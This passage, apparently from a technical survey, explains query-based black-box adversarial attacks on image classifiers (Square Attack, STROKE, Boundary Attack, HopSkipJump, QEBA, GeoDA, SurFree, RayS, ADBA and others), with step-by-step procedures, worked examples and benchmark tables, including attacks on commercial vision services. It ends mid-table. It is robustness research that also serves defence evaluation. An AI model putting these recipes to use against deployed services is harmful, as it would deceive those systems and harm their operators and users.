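A new square overwrites any previous changes there, so the attack, unlike SimBA, can correct its earlier choices. The perturbation also stays at full size throughout. If a value is at −ε and the new sign is positive, it moves by 2ε in one step, or 0.1 at the usual budget of 0.05.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. The side of a square that covers a share p of an image w pixels wide is √(p·w²), rounded to a whole number. With p = 0.05 and w = 224, that is √(0.05 × 50,176) ≈ 50. The attack halves p at set points, which for a budget of 10,000 queries gives these sizes:

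| From iteration | Share of the image | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Large squares make rapid progress at first, and small ones refine the pattern later. The attack scales this schedule of square sizes in proportion to the query budget.

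Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on three ImageNet networks, using an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6%; 957 | 98.6%; 727 | 98.0%; 394 |
| Parsimonious | 98.5%; 722 | not reported | not reported |
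| SignHunter | 99.0%; 471 | 99.9%; 129 | 99.7%; 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7%; 197 | 100%; 73 | 100%; 31 |

The bandits results are better than those in the original paper because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in its code. On VGG-16, the median for Square Attack was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The attack needs more queries when the perturbation limit is smaller. With ε = 4/255, about a third of the usual limit, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 652, though the success rate was still 99.7%.

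The targeted version minimizes a different loss, which measures how far the classifier is from full confidence in the target class. Using the margin was less efficient, perhaps because the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, so successive squares cancel each other's effects. On Inception v3, the attack reached every target class with an average of 4,584 queries, compared with 7,184 for the parsimonious attack and 8,814 for SignHunter.

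Under an L2 budget, increasing the perturbation in one region means reducing it in another. The L2 version therefore erases the perturbation in one random square and uses the freed budget in another. It did well in untargeted attacks, but in targeted attacks on Inception v3 it failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for bandits, which estimates the gradient, and 25.5% for SimBA-DCT.

### Where the savings come from

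Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested versions of the attack with some of its features removed. All of these succeeded on every image on ResNet-50.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
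| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The simplest version changes scattered pixels with unrelated signs, yet it needs little more than half of the 727 queries that the bandits attack averages on the same network. Because this version uses no knowledge of images, that part of the saving must come from testing full-size changes and keeping the ones that help. Most of the remaining saving comes from grouping the pixels and giving them the same sign.

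Changing all the pixels in a square with the same sign helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. If all the slopes in a 50-by-50-pixel square were equal, a change with one sign would add up 2,500 equal contributions. With independent signs, most contributions would cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 40.

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the square shape by how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A change can affect that sum most if it covers the filter's whole window. Among shapes with the same area, a square or near-square contains the most windows. For example, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 windows of 3 by 3 pixels, while a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14 and a 3 by 12 rectangle contains 10.

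This argument only gives an upper limit on the change in the first layer, which does not by itself explain a wrong label. The experiment suggests that compactness matters more than exact squareness, because rectangles of varying proportions needed only 20 more queries than squares. The advantage also depends on where the search takes place. A variant of NES beat Square Attack in Stable Diffusion's compressed representation, where squares probably have no special relation to the gradient.

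Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a convergence result as well, but for a simpler setting. It assumes that the loss is smooth, that nothing limits the size of the perturbation, and that the random updates average to zero. With step size γ, the updates must also satisfy two conditions for some positive constants C and C̃:

- E‖δ‖² ≤ γ²C, so that they are not too large;
- E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ C̃γ‖v‖ for every direction v, so that they do not systematically miss any direction.

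Under these conditions, if the step size is proportional to 1/√T for a run of T steps, the search comes arbitrarily close to a point with zero gradient as T grows. Such a point need not be an adversarial image. The final attack breaks the second condition because it changes each square by a single sign per colour channel. A chessboard pattern of +1 and −1 sums to zero over any square with an even side, so these changes make no progress along a gradient with that pattern. The proof does cover squares whose pixels have independent signs, but that version needed 153 queries on average, compared with 73 for the final attack.

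### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Square Attack never estimates a gradient, so gradient masking does not give it a wrong search direction. It compares the scores of two images that differ by as much as 2ε across a region, so it can make progress wherever a large change lowers the margin, no matter how flat or jagged the margin is between the two images. Heavy rounding of the scores can still stall it, because it rejects every proposal that leaves the margin unchanged.

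A digit classifier trained with logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large scores, kept 70.6% accuracy after one run of projected gradient descent and 5.0% after a run with 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 2.6%. Another defence averaged the network's outputs over random points around the image. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 76.1% under projected gradient descent and 0.4% under Square Attack.

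This is why *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes Square Attack in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks for testing defences. The other three are white-box attacks. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, and the third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack runs once, for 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. The settings are the same for every model, so that a poor choice of settings cannot make a defence look strong.

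Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components using AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. For all but one model, they found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. On one CIFAR-10 defence with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, the attack that looks for the smallest perturbation found no adversarial images. The better of the two gradient descent attacks reduced accuracy to 32.3%, Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

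Square Attack alone lowered accuracy below the reported figure for 17 of the 49 models, including all nine handwritten-digit models. But it is a poor test by itself. A well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 53.1% accuracy under Square Attack but 44.0% under the full set of attacks. Another defence kept 71.4% under Square Attack but only 0.5% under one of the gradient descent attacks.

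### A few pixels or a few strokes

Some attacks limit the number of pixels that may change instead of the size of each change. One percent of a 224 by 224 image is about 500 pixels, and the attacker can give them any colour. Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues published in 2022, applies random search to this problem. Its patch version, Patch-RS, optimises a single connected patch. IMPACT, from 2025, uses an evolutionary search to combine several irregular patches.

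*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the patches with thin, straight strokes. Each stroke is a filled rectangle with a random position, angle and colour, typically 24 pixels long and one or two wide in untargeted attacks. The attack first adds strokes one at a time, trying 25 candidates for each and keeping the one that most reduces confidence in the original label. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, it removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 replacements and keeps any improvement.

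The results below use a nominal coverage of 2% and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages count each failure as 10,000 queries. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding small filters across it.

| Network | Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries, untargeted | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% |
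| ResNet-50 | IMPACT | 96.4% | 1,044 | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Patch-RS | 93.6% | 1,408 | 20.0% |
| VGG-16 | STROKE | 100% | 176 | 80.0% |
| VGG-16 | IMPACT | 95.2% | 1,069 | 35.4% |
| VGG-16 | Patch-RS | 94.4% | 1,191 | 30.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | STROKE | 95.2% | 1,131 | 70.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | IMPACT | 95.0% | 1,157 | 48.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch-RS | 91.8% | 1,524 | 17.8% |

At 1% coverage and 5,000 queries, untargeted success on ResNet-50 was 90.0% for STROKE, 87.2% for IMPACT and 82.4% for Patch-RS.

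These comparisons are less even than they look because STROKE stops adding strokes when the average coverage of a whole batch of images reaches the limit. Images that it fools early keep their few strokes and hold the average down, so the most resistant images can end up with more than 2% coverage. The comparisons are also uneven because the figures for IMPACT and Patch-RS come from the IMPACT paper. When Gupta and colleagues reran all three on ResNet-50 with the same images and hardware, IMPACT averaged 839 queries, close to STROKE's 796. STROKE had a clearer advantage in computing time, taking 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 22.53 for IMPACT and 0.77 for Patch-RS.

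Replacing strokes helps most when they may cover only a small part of the image. With slightly shorter strokes on ResNet-50, the second phase, which replaces strokes, raised success from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. Part of that gain may come from the extra queries, since the version without replacement stopped once it had added all its strokes. The exact shape matters less. Circles of about the same area succeeded on 96.8% of images on ResNet-50, and on the vision transformer they needed fewer queries than strokes did.

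Adversarial training against small perturbations gave no protection against STROKE. The attack succeeded on every image against a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity changes of 4/255, and it averaged 243 queries, fewer than for the ordinary network. Against a network with PatchGuard, a defence designed for localised changes, STROKE succeeded on only 55.2% of images and averaged 4,817 queries.

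## How can an attack work when the model returns only a label?

Score-based attacks depend on a number that changes slightly whenever the image does, but a label is constant almost everywhere and changes only at the decision boundary. If a classifier labels a picture "cat" with a margin of 0.50, it will almost certainly label all 50 noisy copies in a round of NES "cat" too, so every finite difference is zero. Random search also gets stuck, because a change that lowers the margin to 0.01 returns the same label as a change that does nothing. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that label-only attacks must therefore search the narrow region around the decision boundary.

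Most label-only attacks work backwards. They start from an image that the model already misclassifies, usually one very different from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The attacker can calculate the distance to the original without the model, so the attacker needs queries only to check whether the label is still wrong. The attack succeeds if the perturbation shrinks to the permitted size before the queries run out. Because the attack has a misclassified image from the start, papers on label-only attacks often report the distance reached after a given number of queries instead of a success rate.

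### Blending in the original

Ilyas and colleagues described one such attack in the 2018 paper that applied NES to image classifiers. They first considered a service that returns only the top label and its probability. Their attack works as follows:

1. Take an image of the target class and limit every pixel value to within 0.5 of the original's.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target class's probability with NES, and take a step that raises it.
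3. Tighten the limit by 0.001, as long as the target class remains the top label. If it doesn't, try a shorter step or a smaller tightening.
4. Repeat until the limit is 0.05.

The target class has to remain the top-ranked class because otherwise the model stops returning its probability. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 at this pace takes 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries for the gradient estimates alone. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as the same group's attack needed when the model returned all the scores.

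A version of the attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that didn't add up to 1. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and stopped at a limit of 0.1, producing a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%.

When the service returns no scores, the attack needs a substitute for the probability. Ilyas and colleagues used the label's stability under random noise. They made 50 copies of the image, changed every pixel value in each copy by a random amount of up to 0.001, and queried them all. If the service returns one label per image, the substitute score is the share of copies that get the target label. An image that keeps the label in 43 of 50 copies is probably further inside the target class's region than one that keeps it in 40. If the service returns a ranked list of labels, the score also uses the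 target's position in the list, which makes it finer-grained.

With this substitute, each of the 50 images in a round of NES needs 50 noisy copies, so one gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries. The label-only attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is about 54 times the median when the top score is visible, and the extra copies account for nearly all of the difference. The substitute score is also informative only near the boundary, since every noisy copy of an image deep inside the target region keeps the same label. Tightening the limit helps because it repeatedly pushes the image back towards the boundary.

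### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which does without a substitute score. An untargeted attack starts from pure noise, redrawn until the model gives it a wrong label. A targeted attack starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class. Each round then has three steps:

1. Draw random noise, scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original, and adjust it so that this distance stays the same. This is the sideways step.
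2. Query the result. If the label is no longer wrong, discard the step and draw again.
3. Otherwise, move a little towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it goes. When sideways steps are so short that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half should keep the wrong label, because each is equally likely to land on either side. The attack therefore lengthens the sideways step when half or more keep the wrong label and shortens it when clearly fewer do. It adjusts the step towards the original image according to that step's own success rate. This step usually has to get shorter as the image approaches the original, and the attack has converged when this step's length approaches zero.

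A targeted attack starts with an image that the model labels correctly. One of Brendel and colleagues' examples starts with a photograph of a Dalmatian and moves it towards a photograph of a cat, while the model keeps labelling it a Dalmatian. That label becomes an error only when people would call the picture a cat. After around 10,000 queries no trace of the dog was left, but stopping much earlier can leave parts of both animals visible. Recent targeted attacks such as *GuidedRay* still depend on a starting image from the target class.

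On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, measured over 20 images. The final perturbations were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, with a median squared change of 0.0000001 per pixel value. A typical change was therefore about 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness level, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase most of it. Many of the queries thus added precision that an attacker on a real service could not use. Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer queries are enough if the change only has to be imperceptible.

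The Boundary Attack is slow, but masking a model's gradients does not stop it. Defensive distillation masks gradients by training a network so that its probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. This had seemed to protect models, and the fast gradient sign method failed completely against distilled networks. The Boundary Attack still worked, with perturbations whose L2 norm was about 8% larger than on undistilled networks for handwritten digits and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10.

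Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. Some perturbations were as small as those for ImageNet networks, but most had a typical change of 0.03 to 0.1 per pixel value, or about 8 to 25 brightness levels.

### Finding which way the boundary faces

A rejected step in the Boundary Attack costs a query and contributes almost nothing to the search. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of the rejections. Their attack estimates the boundary's normal, which is the direction at right angles to it, from both kinds of answer. Each round works as follows:

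1. **Binary search.** Query the midpoint between the original and the current image, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. For an L2 attack on a 224 by 224 colour image, the published settings take 26 queries.
2. **Normal.** From the boundary image x, send B copies, each moved a tiny distance δ in a random direction u of length 1. Record φ = +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is not, then average the directions with these signs.
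3. **Step.** Move along the estimated normal, away from the original's region. In round t, first try a step as long as the current distance divided by √t, and halve it until the label is wrong.
4. Return to the binary search.

The estimate in step 2 is

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u

The attack keeps the directions that lead into the wrong-label region and reverses those that lead out of it. All of them then lean towards the wrong-label side of the boundary, and their parts along the boundary tend to cancel. The attack starts with 100 directions and increases the number in proportion to √t. It also subtracts the average answer from each φ, because the binary search always stops slightly on the wrong-label side, where +1 is more common than −1.

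In a two-pixel example, the original image is at (0, 0) and the model gives a wrong label wherever the first coordinate is at least 3. The boundary is then a vertical line with normal (1, 0), and the closest misclassified point to the original is (3, 0). The attack starts on the boundary at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the original. Moving straight towards the original would immediately restore the correct label.

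Suppose the two random directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first crosses the boundary and gets +1, while the second leads back and gets −1. The average is ½ [(0.6, 0.8) − (−0.8, 0.6)] = (0.7, 0.1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the true normal. If we use the exact normal for simplicity, the first step has length 5 and leads to (8, 4). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (3, 1.5), which reduces the distance to the original from 5 to 3.35. Further rounds bring smaller gains.

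| Round | Step length | Point after the step | New boundary point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | (8, 4) | (3, 1.5) | 3.35 |
| 2 | 2.37 | (5.37, 1.5) | (3, 0.84) | 3.11 |
| 3 | 1.80 | (4.80, 0.84) | (3, 0.52) | 3.05 |

Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of search converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. The proof assumes exact normals and a step size that shrinks faster than 1/√t, so it doesn't quite apply to the attack itself. If the boundary is curved, that point also may not be the closest one to the original.

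Their experiments on ResNet-50 used 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

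An L-infinity version, which uses only the signs of the estimated normal, reached a median perturbation of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000 in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, the median was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, above the usual budget of 0.05. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues started from a random image of the target class, from which the search can get stuck far from the best solution.

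HopSkipJump also depends on finding the boundary precisely. When a defence classified each digit by a majority vote over random points around it, the answers near the boundary became inconsistent, which made the binary search unstable. With a coarser binary search, the attack succeeded on 93% of digits, using at most 2,000 queries and a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 3. Chen and colleagues suggest that services could instead limit queries near the boundary, or widen it by answering "unknown" when confidence is low.

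*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces the attack's techniques to earlier research on digital watermarks, the hidden marks that identify an image's owner. From 1997, researchers trying to remove these marks had only a detector's yes-or-no output to work with. They used binary search to find the boundary between the two outputs, estimated the boundary's normal, and restricted the search to smaller spaces.

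### Probing fewer directions

In the plane, two directions were enough for a good estimate. An image has far more dimensions, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, calculated how much this matters. For tiny steps in B perpendicular directions, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true normal is

c · √(B/m)

where m is the number of pixel values and c is a constant, about 0.8 for large images. With 100 directions and 150,528 values, the cosine is 0.02. Exact slopes along the same 100 directions would give 0.026, so at the boundary a bare label is nearly as useful as a score for this purpose. The greater handicap of label-only attacks is probably the long way from the starting image to the original.

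QEBA runs HopSkipJump but draws its random directions from a smaller space with n dimensions. If ρ is the length of the part of the normal that lies in this space, as a share of its full length, the expected cosine becomes

c · ρ · √(B/n)

The smaller space helps only if ρ is greater than √(n/m). A randomly chosen space gives about that value, so it offers no gain. Li and colleagues used 9,408 dimensions, one-sixteenth of the total, so ρ must exceed 0.25. They report that ρ can reach 0.5, which doubles the cosine to about 0.04. They give the cosine as 0.06, but that is more than their formula allows. QEBA has three versions, each with its own assumption about where the normal lies.

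| Version | Source of the random directions | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| QEBA-S | Patterns of 56 by 56 pixels, enlarged to full size | Neighbouring pixels have similar slopes |
| QEBA-F | Mixtures of low-frequency waves | Most of the gradient consists of smooth, broad patterns |
| QEBA-I | The main patterns in 280,000 gradients from other models | Different models' gradients share these patterns |

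For the third version, the attacker also needs other models and many images. Li and colleagues tested all three in targeted attacks on ResNet-18, a smaller ImageNet network, with 50 pairs of images. They counted an attack as successful if the mean squared change per pixel value was at most 0.001, or an L2 norm of about 12.

| Attack | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
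| HopSkipJump | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| QEBA-S | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| QEBA-F | 42% | 76% | 96% |
| QEBA-I | 36% | 74% | 98% |

The advantage over HopSkipJump is clear, but the three versions never differ by more than three images, so the test can't show which assumption is best. In all three, the closest misclassified image may lie outside the smaller space, in which case the attack makes faster progress at first but ends farther from the original image.

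Li and colleagues also adapted the estimate to services that accept only 8-bit images. Rounding changes the tiny steps, so their attack rounds each copy before sending it and averages the changes left after rounding instead of the directions it originally drew.

### Assuming that the boundary is flat

If the boundary were flat, the shortest path from the original image to the boundary would follow the boundary's normal. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, used this fact to design an untargeted attack, citing evidence that the boundaries of deep networks curve little near ordinary images. GeoDA estimates the normal from plus and minus answers, much as HopSkipJump does, but then returns to the original image and moves outward along that normal until the label changes. In the plane example, this would reach the best point, (3, 0), in the first round.

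Real boundaries curve slightly, so the attack repeats the procedure from each new boundary point. Rahmati and colleagues prove that it converges to the smallest L2 perturbation if the curvature is low enough relative to the distance and the number of queries is unlimited. They also derive how to divide a limited query budget among the rounds. A rough estimate is enough early on, when the perturbation can still shrink a lot, but later rounds need more accuracy. With the paper's settings, each round gets about 40% more queries than the one before.

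They compared the attacks on ResNet-50 with 350 ImageNet images. The table again gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA, all directions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies only | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

Limiting the search to low frequencies reduces the distance by 31% at 1,000 queries but only by 5% at 20,000. GeoDA's lead over HopSkipJump is less certain than it appears in the table. In Chen and colleagues' own test, also on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached distances of 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84, smaller at every budget than those of GeoDA with all directions. The choice of images and settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of attack.

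SurFree relies on flatness too but never estimates the normal. Maho and colleagues observed that HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA make no progress while they collect answers for an estimate, so a graph of distance against queries shows long plateaus. SurFree uses those queries to try out new images instead:

1. Choose a random direction, and consider the plane that contains it, the original and the current boundary image.
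2. Draw the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current image. If the boundary is flat, it crosses the plane in a straight line, and the point on that line closest to the original lies on this circle.
3. Query points on the circle at angles of 30, 20 and 10 degrees to either side, as seen from the original, and stop at the first one with a wrong label.
4. Refine the angle with a binary search. If none of the six points works, choose another direction and make the angles slightly smaller.

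In the plane example, the circle passes through (0, 0), (3, 4) and the best point, (3, 0). A successful move by an angle θ multiplies the distance by cos θ, so a 30-degree move reduces it by 13%. In a real image, each random plane contains only a small part of the possible improvement, so the attack has to try many planes.

Maho and colleagues ran all four attacks on ResNet-18 from the same starting images. The table shows how often each brought the L2 norm down to 10 or less in untargeted attacks on 350 ImageNet images.

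| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

SurFree's advantage is greatest when queries are scarce. QEBA overtakes it at around 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 the mean distance is 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump and 4.63 for GeoDA. In Rahmati and colleagues' test, however, GeoDA beat HopSkipJump at every budget. This may be partly because that test reported medians, and a few difficult images can raise a mean but hardly affect a median.

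Much of SurFree's speed also comes from its choice of directions. It builds them from wave patterns within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and makes them stronger where the original image has strong patterns. After 1,000 queries, the mean distance was 10.22 with these directions and 17.20 with unrestricted ones. When SurFree used waves across the whole image, as QEBA and GeoDA do, it stayed ahead only for about the first 800 queries.

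Later attacks further refine the estimate of the normal. TtBA, for example, combines the estimated normal with the current direction from the original image and checks the boundary's curvature to avoid getting trapped. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, still find that attacks of this type typically need many queries. Another line of work, ray search, looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image, without estimating the normal.

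## How did label-only attacks come down from thousands of queries to tens?

A bare label says nothing about how close an attack is to success, but the distance to the decision boundary does, and an attacker can measure it with labels alone. For a direction v, let g(v) be the distance from the original image x to the boundary along that direction:

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the model mislabels x + r · v/‖v‖

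A small turn of v usually changes this distance only slightly, so an attacker can lower g step by step, much as a score-based attacker lowers the margin. In the earlier plane example, where the model mislabels points whose first coordinate is at least 3, g is 5 in the direction (3, 4) and falls to its minimum of 3 in the direction (1, 0). Ray searches minimise g, and later ones need fewer queries mainly because they measure g less often and start from better directions.

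### From exact distances to signs

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, introduced this formulation with an attack called OPT. It first moves in the direction of an image from another class until the label changes, then finds the exact crossing by binary search. To improve the direction, it estimates the gradient of g from random directions u:

ĝ = [g(v + βu) − g(v)] / β · u

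This is the finite difference that NES uses, with a distance in place of a score. OPT averages 20 such estimates with β = 0.005. Each value of g needs its own binary search, which takes tens of queries, so one gradient estimate can take hundreds.

On ResNet-50, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 3.11 after about 237,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after about 261,000. The gain in queries was modest, but the formulation also works on models that have no gradient. Cheng and colleagues used OPT to fool gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. This was possible because the distance to the boundary usually still changes smoothly.

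*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) removed most of the binary searches. To learn whether a new direction is better, the attacker can query the image at the current distance g(v) along it. A wrong label means the boundary is closer in the new direction, and a correct label means it is farther away. In the plane example, the current direction (0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 5. At that distance, the direction (0.8, 0.6) leads to (4, 3), where the label is wrong, so it is an improvement. The direction (0, 1) leads to (0, 5), where the label is correct, so it is not.

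Sign-OPT typically does this for 200 slightly altered directions. It adds up the alterations that lengthened the distance, subtracts those that shortened it, and moves v in the opposite direction to the result. It runs a binary search only after this move, to measure the new distance. Sign-OPT took 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks, including OPT. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and ended with slightly smaller perturbations.

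### Directions of plus and minus ones

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate gradients. It is designed for the L-infinity norm and, like the score-based attack SignHunter, searches only the corners of the permitted cube. Every pixel value therefore moves up or down by the same amount, and each entry of v is +1 or −1. Here g(v) means the size of that change, which is also the L-infinity norm of the perturbation.

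Suppose an image has four pixel values, which change by a, b, c and d, and the model gives a wrong label once 3a − b + 2c − 2d reaches 0.4. Along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), a change of size r makes this sum 2r, so the distance to a wrong label is 0.2. The simplest version of RayS flips one sign in the direction at a time and queries the model along the new direction at the shortest distance found so far.

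| Sign flipped | Direction tested | Distance tested | Sum | Label | Best distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.8 | Correct | 0.2 |
| Second | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Third | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | Correct | 0.1 |
| Fourth | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.8 | Wrong | 0.05 |

Flipping the first or third sign takes only one query. The label is still correct at the best distance so far, so the boundary in that direction must be farther away, provided that the ray crosses it only once. RayS runs a binary search only if the label at that distance is wrong. The final direction, (1, −1, 1, −1), has the same signs as the slopes 3, −1, 2 and −2, so RayS has found the direction that the fast gradient sign method would have computed from the gradient.

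Flipping 150,528 signs one by one would take far too many queries, so RayS starts by flipping the whole list and then repeatedly halves the blocks, as SignHunter does. Testing every block down to a 512th of the image takes 1,023 flips. An attacker with 1,000 queries never reaches blocks smaller than about 294 values, but blocks of that size are evidently small enough for most images.

Chen and Gu compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

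| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 21.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 39.9% |
| RayS | 99.8% | 98.9% |

RayS needed a median of 296 queries on ResNet-50 and 370 on Inception v3. The other three attacks were designed mainly for the L2 norm, so part of the difference comes from testing them on a task they were not optimised for.

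RayS also showed that some defences were weaker than they had seemed. One CIFAR-10 network kept 72.8% accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but only 44.5% under RayS with up to 40,000 queries. On a network with standard adversarial training, RayS was slightly weaker than projected gradient descent, leaving 54.0% accuracy instead of 51.1%. Chen and Gu suggest that a white-box attack's loss function can be an unreliable guide, because an image with a higher loss is not always closer to being misclassified. RayS instead measures progress by the distance from the original image to the decision boundary, and a shorter distance is always an improvement.

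### Comparing two directions without measuring either

When a flip passes the check, RayS spends about ten queries on finding the new distance to within 0.001. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, pointed out that this precision is wasted early in an attack, when the distance is still far above the perturbation budget. The attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. ADBA works as follows:

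1. Flip two neighbouring blocks separately, which gives two candidate directions.
2. Query both at the best distance so far. If both labels are correct, discard both candidates.
3. If exactly one label is wrong, keep that candidate.
4. If both are wrong, try a shorter distance. Lengthen it if both labels become correct and shorten it if both are still wrong, until exactly one is wrong. Keep that candidate and record the trial distance as the new best.

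The four-pixel example shows the last step. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), flipping the second sign would bring the boundary to 0.1, and flipping the fourth would bring it to about 0.067, but the attacker knows neither figure. (These two pixels aren't neighbours, but they make a clearer example.)

| Trial distance | Second sign flipped | Fourth sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.1 | Wrong | Wrong |
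| 0.05 | Correct | Correct |
| 0.075 | Correct | Wrong |

After eight queries, the attacker knows that flipping the fourth sign is better and that the boundary in that direction is at most 0.075 away. Two full binary searches would have taken about twenty.

The best trial distance is one that each candidate has an even chance of beating. The chance that exactly one candidate beats it is then ½, so a comparison takes two rounds on average, or four queries. Halving the distance is usually too large a cut, because most flips change it only a little. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to measured distances and found a median of roughly three quarters of the current best. With trial distances chosen this way, a comparison took 3.4 to 3.9 queries on six ImageNet networks, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for halving.

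On ResNet-50, with the same budgets as in Chen and Gu's test, this version of ADBA succeeded on 99.3% of images with a median of 273 queries. RayS succeeded on 98.8% with a median of 721. The RayS median is more than twice what Chen and Gu had reported on the same type of network, perhaps because Wang and colleagues attacked a newer trained version.

### Starting close to the boundary

RayS and ADBA both start by making the whole image brighter, which is a poor guess at the gradient's signs. Liu and colleagues looked for a better first direction that costs no queries. Their attack, DPAttack, builds it from the image itself:

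1. Cut the image into small blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and describe each block as a sum of wave patterns.
2. For each pattern, measure how much its strength varies from block to block.
3. Draw random noise for each pattern in proportion to that variation, and convert the noise back into pixel changes.
4. Keep only the signs.

The table shows how far the boundary was from the original image in various starting directions on ResNet-50.

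| Start | Average L-infinity distance | Median L-infinity distance | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
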